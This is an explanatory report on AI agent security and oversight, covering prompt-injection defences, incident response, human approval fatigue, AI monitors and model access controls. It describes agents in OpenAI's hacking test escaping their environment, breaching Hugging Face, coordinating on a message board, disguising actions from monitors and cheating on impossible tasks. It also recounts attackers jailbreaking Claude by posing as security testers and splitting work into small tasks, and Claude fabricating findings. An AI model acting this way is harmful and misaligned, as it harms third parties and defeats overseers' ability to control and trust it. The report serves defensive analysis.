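Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI also used. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with provable security. In the revised version that June, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. "Provable" means that the guarantee follows from the interpreter's rules and doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken against a better attacker, as a measured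 attack success rate can.

However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write. It also covers only actions and the movement of data, not the truth of what the agent reports. The fake marketing email, for example, tried to hide a message about a contract deadline. CaMeL would stop it from getting the message marked as read, because a plan to summarise the inbox has no such step. But the email might still mislead the second model into leaving the deadline out of the summary.

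CaMeL's drawbacks are also greater for some users than the loss of seven percentage points suggests. It suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request alone. It doesn't suit "Deal with the list Maria sent", because the steps are in Maria's email, which the first model isn't allowed to read. Open-ended requests like this are a large part of an agent's appeal. CaMeL is also more expensive to run, since the models had to produce nearly three times as much text for the median task in the tests.

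Later designs try to recover some of this flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a system that still lets the agent plan step by step. The system tracks whether untrusted text could have influenced the agent, and blocks consequential actions if it could have. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Planning ahead is difficult for these agents because they normally look at the screen before each click. The paper's planner writes out the whole task beforehand, with branches for what the screen might show. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use, so a guarantee still means a large loss of performance for this kind of work.

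These designs suit a procurement agent, because paying an invoice involves much the same steps every time, but they are a poor fit for a personal assistant that handles whatever arrives in the inbox.

### Low-risk tasks only?

Even with these measures, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting with clearly defined tasks and widening an agent's access in stages, without ever giving it broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping, since abolishing it may be safer than giving it to an agent. Until standards mature, they advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

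On a literal reading, nobody should deploy the procurement agent, however well it is secured, because it handles money and contracts, which are sensitive and not low-risk. An agent that prepares payments for a person to release might barely qualify for deployment.

Organisations don't follow this rule. The agencies observe at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". The uses that Booth and colleagues considered for NIST's project include an agent that analyses security information and acts on it. They acknowledge that this use carries elevated risk because the data are so sensitive. The assistants that read employees' email at Anthropic don't fit the rule either.

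The agencies' own recommendations also fit poorly with the rule. They call for human approval of high-impact actions and for special credentials for privileged ones, and an agent confined to low-risk tasks would rarely need either. The rule makes most sense as a starting point for organisations that haven't yet put the other measures in place, and many probably haven't. The rest can judge an agent's risk better by the worst thing it could do with its access than by the name of its task. If an assistant meant only to sort mail can also send it, a hijacker could use it to leak the entire mailbox.

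### When something goes wrong anyway

Incident response means detecting a failure, limiting the damage and getting back to normal, and much of the work happens before anything fails. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends four preparations for an AI system: listing its accounts, keys and other machine identities; mapping where its data go; documenting how it fails; and working out which parts the organisation can isolate without breaking its operations. The last matters a great deal for the procurement agent, because other agents rely on its decisions. If staff shut it down without knowing that, the accounting agent may keep recording payments that the bank has frozen.

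When the staff discover the fraud, they would revoke the agent's credentials and freeze outgoing payments. They would copy its logs and memory before changing anything, trace the payments back to the converter, and warn the bank and the suppliers. They would restore a clean version of the agent only after these steps, and they should confirm that the original weakness is gone before letting it pay anyone.

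The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a similar sequence in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies define a "super intelligence agent" as a generative model with scaffolding and tools, which describes the agents already in use. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers. They recommend single-use computing environments, network access through a monitored gateway, and security designed with the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration.

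The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, and near-misses, in which such a breach was a foreseeable or imminent risk but didn't happen. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, since an adversary gave the instruction, so the hijacked procurement agent would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In May, NIST's *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had similarly separated attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance planned for each. In practice, staff who discover a strange payment won't know at first whether an attacker prompted it, so they need a plan that works in both cases. They may also not know whose job it is to respond. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting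 of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work.

Sources disagree somewhat about how new the problem is. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent testing failures at leading AI companies on faulty test environments, and says that years-old security standards would have prevented the faults. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, likewise point to long-standing good practice. NIST, NSA and CISA agree that the traditional principles matter, but think that agents' autonomy and hacking skill raise new considerations. Both views can be right, because a misconfigured server is an old mistake that could once go unexploited for years, but an agent that probes everything within reach may find it the same day.

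Parnes (2026) raises another objection to NIST's October practices in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, arguing that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include setting up a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and coordinating with those parties afterwards. But the practices are voluntary and written for whoever runs the agent. If someone else's agent breaks into a company's systems, the company can't revoke that agent's credentials or read its logs, and may not know that an agent was involved.

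Such a company can at least prepare. In a self-check, the security training organisation SANS asks security teams whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers. The plan would still depend on the vendor's willingness to help. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents, which would make it harder for a vendor to keep quiet.

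## Can people supervise agents that work faster than they do?

Human approval, stop controls and audit logs protect an organisation only if somebody uses them well. A person has to read a request before approving it, notice trouble in time to stop it, or find an unusual payment in a long log. Agents make this difficult because one person may be responsible for thousands of actions a day. The evidence so far suggests that people can't check every action at that pace. They can still make a few important decisions well, but only if those decisions reach them with the right information and they are free to say no.

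### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) explains that researchers who study how people work with machines treat automation as a continuum. At one end, the machine only makes a suggestion. Further along, it acts unless someone stops it, or reports what it has already done. An organisation can supervise its procurement agent in roughly the same ways: approving each payment, watching the agent and stepping in, or reviewing the payments afterwards.

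Requiring a person to approve each payment gives the most control. To do this properly, an accounts clerk needs to see the invoice, the order and the agent's reason for paying, and needs time to compare them. The clerk also needs to know the business well enough to spot an order that makes no sense, and to be free to refuse without getting into trouble for the delay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an approver has to keep the agent's whole plan and earlier actions in mind, and that current interfaces do little to help. For example, a payment that looks fine by itself may be the third to the same supplier that week. Some products let the person change an action as well as approve or refuse it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand back control so that a person can edit the action's details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research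 Priorities*.

Watching means that the agent acts without waiting, while a person follows its work and can interrupt. The person needs a live view, steady attention and the skill to recognise trouble early. They also need permission to stop the agent on suspicion alone, because money may already be lost by the time they are certain. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. One person can watch one agent this way but would struggle to watch ten.

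People can review an agent's work afterwards at their own pace, but they can repair only reversible harm. They need complete records that the agent couldn't alter, the skill to reconstruct what happened, and the authority to reverse payments and keep the agent switched off. Long records are hard to use even when complete. An agent with incomplete instructions may assume something important, for example that two suppliers with similar names are the same firm, and never mention it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find such choices and show the user the evidence for them.

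Some checkpoints are also less reliable than they look. The scaffolding enforces some of them, but others are only written instructions to stop and check with someone, and an agent that overlooks such an instruction will carry on.

### How carefully people check

People who click "approve" over and over eventually stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

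Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run practically any code.

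The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

Anthropic tested how carefully people review an agent's permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic safety check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared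 after 50 or more requests.

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only about 5% of the ones it missed, which are the ones an organisation would want a human to catch.

These numbers probably understate how well people can supervise agents. Mistakes had no consequences for the testers, and most programmers would take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they don't explain why the testers did worse as it went on.

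Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

Supervisors can miss defects even when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents and found that those who missed a hidden defect had generally kept checking. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so an organisation learns little by asking its supervisors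 whether they are sure.

### Why most alerts are false

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people only about suspicious actions. Microsoft, for example, has argued for sending reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions. This greatly reduces the number of requests, but if harmful actions are rare, most of the remaining requests will still be false alarms.

Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An alarm catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises:

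- 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 alerts about harmful actions
- 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 alerts about harmless actions

Only about 10 of the 110 alerts are real, or one in eleven. In general, if a share *r* of actions is harmful, and the alarm catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

*rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Most of the alarm's alerts are false, even though it judges 99% of actions correctly, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Making it more sensitive wouldn't help, since an alarm that caught every harmful action would still raise 100 false alerts. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut the rate at which the alarm flags harmless actions from 1% to about 0.1%. With safer agents, an even smaller share of alerts would be real. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the share would be about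 one in a hundred, and the reviewer would have even less reason to take each alert seriously.

Even so, reviewing 110 alerts is far better than reviewing 10,000 requests. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about nine hours. But the agents might trigger all 110 in one hour, and a reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alerts will be tempted to dismiss the next one too.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a budget. It compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second is less safe, contrary to what most people would expect, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment with people, though it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic's testers showed over a session. Attackers can exploit this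 limit by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, as well as attacks that show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

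The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, when they left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the standing instructions, the automatic review of risky actions and the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. An internal research model did most of the damage. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes this model as highly persistent and never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

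The first signs had come in May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

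The activity continued until an internal service failed on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. However, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

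Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR, a research organisation that OpenAI invited to investigate, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

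On 19 July, OpenAI responded too slowly to the alert. About five and a half hours passed before it began to stop the tests, and in that time agents read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

On 27 June, the staff found the right cause and had two weeks to spare but still made the wrong decision, which a faster alarm would not have fixed. It may have been an easy mistake, since an agent attacking things during a hacking test can look like it is doing its job. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also all fell on weekends, when fewer colleagues are usually around to question such a judgement.

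In late July, before these details were public, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, this would cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. OpenAI was in fact partly aware. That is a different failure, and perhaps a more worrying one, because better monitoring alone won't fix it.

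OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. One of its lessons is that organisations should always have several security controls that work independently. Another lesson concerns the test's 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Persistent agents looked for ways to cheat when they couldn't solve their tasks, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

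OpenAI's monitoring software now reads the models' chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting, in many more training runs and tests. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

The 30-minute rule is an improvement because doubt now leads to a pause. But it will waste a lot of time if most alerts are false, as in the calculation above. Staff will need a quick and reliable way to identify and dismiss false alerts, or they will start dismissing alerts without good reason.

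OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its usual product software and instructions can make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

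### Responsibility in teams of agents

Supervision can also fail because everyone assumes that someone else is checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found it among AI agents that work together.

In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

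The teams' software usually missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' software did. With Claude Opus 4.7, the share of cases caught was 36 percentage points lower for teams. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, it was 59 points lower. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. A company therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent alone, or by testing the team on a different task.

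Each programmer tended to stick to its assigned part. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the complete sepsis software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. On average, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, about the same gain as using a single agent instead of a team. The effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, and raised the share by 32 points.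 The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

OpenAI's human staff may have had a similar problem. One team saw the message board in May and responders connected it to a test in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it in July. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and who may pause or end the activity.

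### Letting AI do the watching

If people are too slow and get tired, AI could do most of the monitoring. There is good evidence that this works for routine checks. Auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security alerts first detected the intrusion at the company, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Most of the attackers' actions had failed, as Forlini notes, so the analysis had to pick out the few that mattered.

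METR's investigation would hardly have been possible without AI agents. Its three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and about 1,300 very long transcripts. At one minute each, the messages and files alone would take one person about 29 working weeks to read, and the investigators had six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

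AI monitors also miss things. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Agents can also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models indicate that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

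Someone also has to decide what to do when the monitor blocks an action. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, who may have paid no attention for hours.

### Slowing agents down

The other option is to slow agents to a pace that people can follow. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an action, 10,000 actions take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Few organisations would accept this for routine work, and their employees might not either, given how many Claude Code users already switch approval requests off. Slowing agents might not make the work much safer, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A supervisor with more time would still need the right evidence and the skill to interpret it.

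Slowing down makes more sense when it applies to only a few decisions. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident of its own in 2026. By October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access and could resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause delayed some research, but it didn't require anyone to approve thousands of actions.

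Individual programmers make similar choices. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in only when necessary, but goes back to reviewing Claude's actions when the work affects other teams. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

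The two approaches therefore work best together. For the procurement agent, software could check every payment, while a person approves new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large sums. That person should see the order and the invoice. Anyone on duty should be able to freeze payments without asking a manager. The hardest part is choosing which decisions a person should review, because an organisation has to choose before it knows what will go wrong.

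## How do AI companies and governments restrict who can use powerful agents?

Approvals, alarms and spending caps work only if whoever runs the agent wants them to. A criminal who uses an agent to break into other people's computers will switch these controls off. The company that provides the model can still refuse to help, and in 2026 the US government began to influence who may use the strongest models. These restrictions make misuse harder and sometimes expose it, but determined attackers still get past them. The restrictions also give a few companies and officials a lot of power over who can use the models.

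### What a provider can do

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model with two levels of access. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Both levels come with usage rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids breaking into systems without the owner's permission, tracking people without their consent and running fake accounts to mislead the public. It allows security research if the system's owner has agreed, though the model usually can't check this. These rules alone won't stop criminals, but they give the company clear grounds for closing an account.

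The provider also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This training has to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Removing dangerous abilities from the model altogether would be safer. However, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, that nobody had found a good way to do this and that it might remove too many useful abilities.

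Because training sometimes fails, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* described a two-stage process. A first check looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything the first check flags. Flagged requests usually go to a weaker model, as in the prompt injection tests on Fable 5.1, so honest users still get an answer. For Fable 5.2, the weaker model is still Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

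At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm.

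Knowing who an attacker is helps a company block them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company can ask consumers for an identity document and a selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds. Identity checks make it harder for someone to return after a ban, but they don't prove that a user has good intentions.

Customers who want to use Mythos for security work must apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants must describe their work and commit to security controls. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could force them to share their access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It reviews new applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government.

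Anthropic continues to monitor accounts after approving them. By default, it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that investigators can find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Some businesses don't want a supplier to hold their data, so Anthropic is introducing a system that stores it on the customer's own infrastructure. Automatic checks still run, but by default the customer does any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Review by the customer should work better when an employee is misusing the model than when the company itself is.

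If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, limit their use or close the account. One of its studies examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of such bans was higher, because the study included only cases with enough detail to analyse.

Providers publish threat reports to help other companies recognise the same attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so checking the account owner's identity would not have stopped them. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos except one attempt to copy the model's abilities. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for only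 about two of the nine months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

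To get past Claude's training, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they gave Claude small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and which data to take.

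Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person contributed more than those minutes suggest, because the attack could not go ahead without their approval. The attackers had also built the software that directed Claude.

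Claude made mistakes that a competent human spy probably wouldn't. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The model's refusals had not prevented the attack, and monitoring stopped it only after some intrusions had succeeded.

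Some outside experts doubted that the agent had been that independent. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Outsiders had little to check, because the report named no victims and included no technical traces of the attack. Anthropic based the 80 to 90% estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't show the calculation. A day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second.

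The exact percentage remains uncertain, but later cases support the broader claim that agents can carry out most of an intrusion. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen state spies, criminals and lone individuals work this way. One Russian-speaking group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. This time the report included technical indicators that other defenders could look for, and Microsoft had already described some of the same methods in July. All these attackers used Anthropic's less powerful models, so reserving the strongest ones for vetted customers would not have stopped them.

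### Government control of releases in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced models before their release if the developers volunteer, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order calls for a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The developer of a covered model can give the government up to 30 days' access before any trusted partner gets the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

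Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that this part of the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, says the administration couldn't lawfully have required licences unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

Within weeks, the government had restricted two companies' models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either model under export controls, which restrict their access to sensitive technology. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Both returned on 1 July,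 according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

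Critics argue that this amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the two cases prove that the order created an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only and says officials reportedly completed it in August but declined to publish it.

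The critics are right about how the system works in practice. No law requires a company to submit a model for vetting, and OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen a rival lose its best models for an indefinite period and had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The system may even be worse than formal licensing, which would normally give companies published criteria and a decision they could challenge.

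Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly calls the system arbitrary and after the fact. It suggests that the government acted less out of fear of the model than because of its long-running dispute with Anthropic over military uses. Yet it notes that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The company objects to how the government used this power, and a clear statute could address much of that objection.

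### Models without a gatekeeper

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's screening, monitoring or bans. They can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and no government can recall the copies. The software needed to turn a model into a hacking agent is also public. Anthropic's September report says that public tools now reproduce much of what the 2025 attackers had built. Restrictions on closed models may therefore burden honest customers while attackers move to open ones. RANE warns that these restrictions could also help Chinese developers win customers abroad.

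The main reply is that restrictions give defenders a head start. While the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, defenders can use the closed ones to fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave an early Mythos model to a small group of security organisations and providers of critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, with safeguards, followed less than three months later. The head start can also shrink if competitors use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic tries to block this, partly because the copy may lack safeguards.

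Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This would help against attackers whatever model they use. But the benefit depends on how quickly defenders act. A water company that takes a year to install a repair gains little from a head start of a few months.

Attackers still use Claude, which might suggest that they find closed models worth the risk of being detected, but Anthropic can't see how many have already switched to open models.

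### When defenders and attackers ask the same questions

A request to find weaknesses in a program could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them, and the wording might be identical. Making a filter stricter therefore stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters strict. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and most of those sessions were probably harmless, as with other alarms for rare events.

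Providers can respond by separating tasks more precisely. Since Fable 5.1, the public model has been allowed to look for weaknesses but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic expected this and other changes to reduce interruptions from its cybersecurity filters in Claude Code by about 60% per session. This helps defenders, but attackers also need to find weaknesses.

Another response is to check who the user is. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's verification programme to the rules that require banks to confirm their customers' identities. If Anthropic had required such verification for security work in 2025, the spies would have needed a convincing company to back up their story. But a record of legitimate security work can mislead. One criminal in the September report claimed to have earned legitimate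 rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted.

Verification therefore works best with continued monitoring, but it still excludes some honest people. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, and only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model as much as a large security firm does, but will find it harder to get full access.

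### The gatekeeper's power over customers

A company that decides who may use a model can also favour itself. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases Fable 5 would give less help with developing frontier AI, without telling the user. Some of the affected users would have been Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to a weaker model. The secrecy was the most troubling part of the original plan, because customers who don't know they are getting worse help have no reason to complain or go elsewhere.

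Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's verified access. A security firm needs separate approval before using that access to serve its own clients. Anthropic can write different usage rules for some government customers.

Government vetting creates a similar problem for the companies themselves. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, which might be reasonable at first but later include restrictions on speech.

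Defenders of gatekeeping can reply that the alternative is to give everyone a capable hacking agent, and that dissatisfied customers can change providers. The June reversal suggests that public pressure can work too. But changing providers helps only if another company offers a comparable model on better terms, which won't help if the government controls every release. Customers would be better protected if gatekeepers had to publish their criteria, tell people when a restriction applies to them and allow independent appeals. Anthropic publishes its general criteria and tells users when a weaker model answers. Officials are keeping the government's framework secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it offers any of these protections.

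## What ethical and cultural principles should guide supervision?

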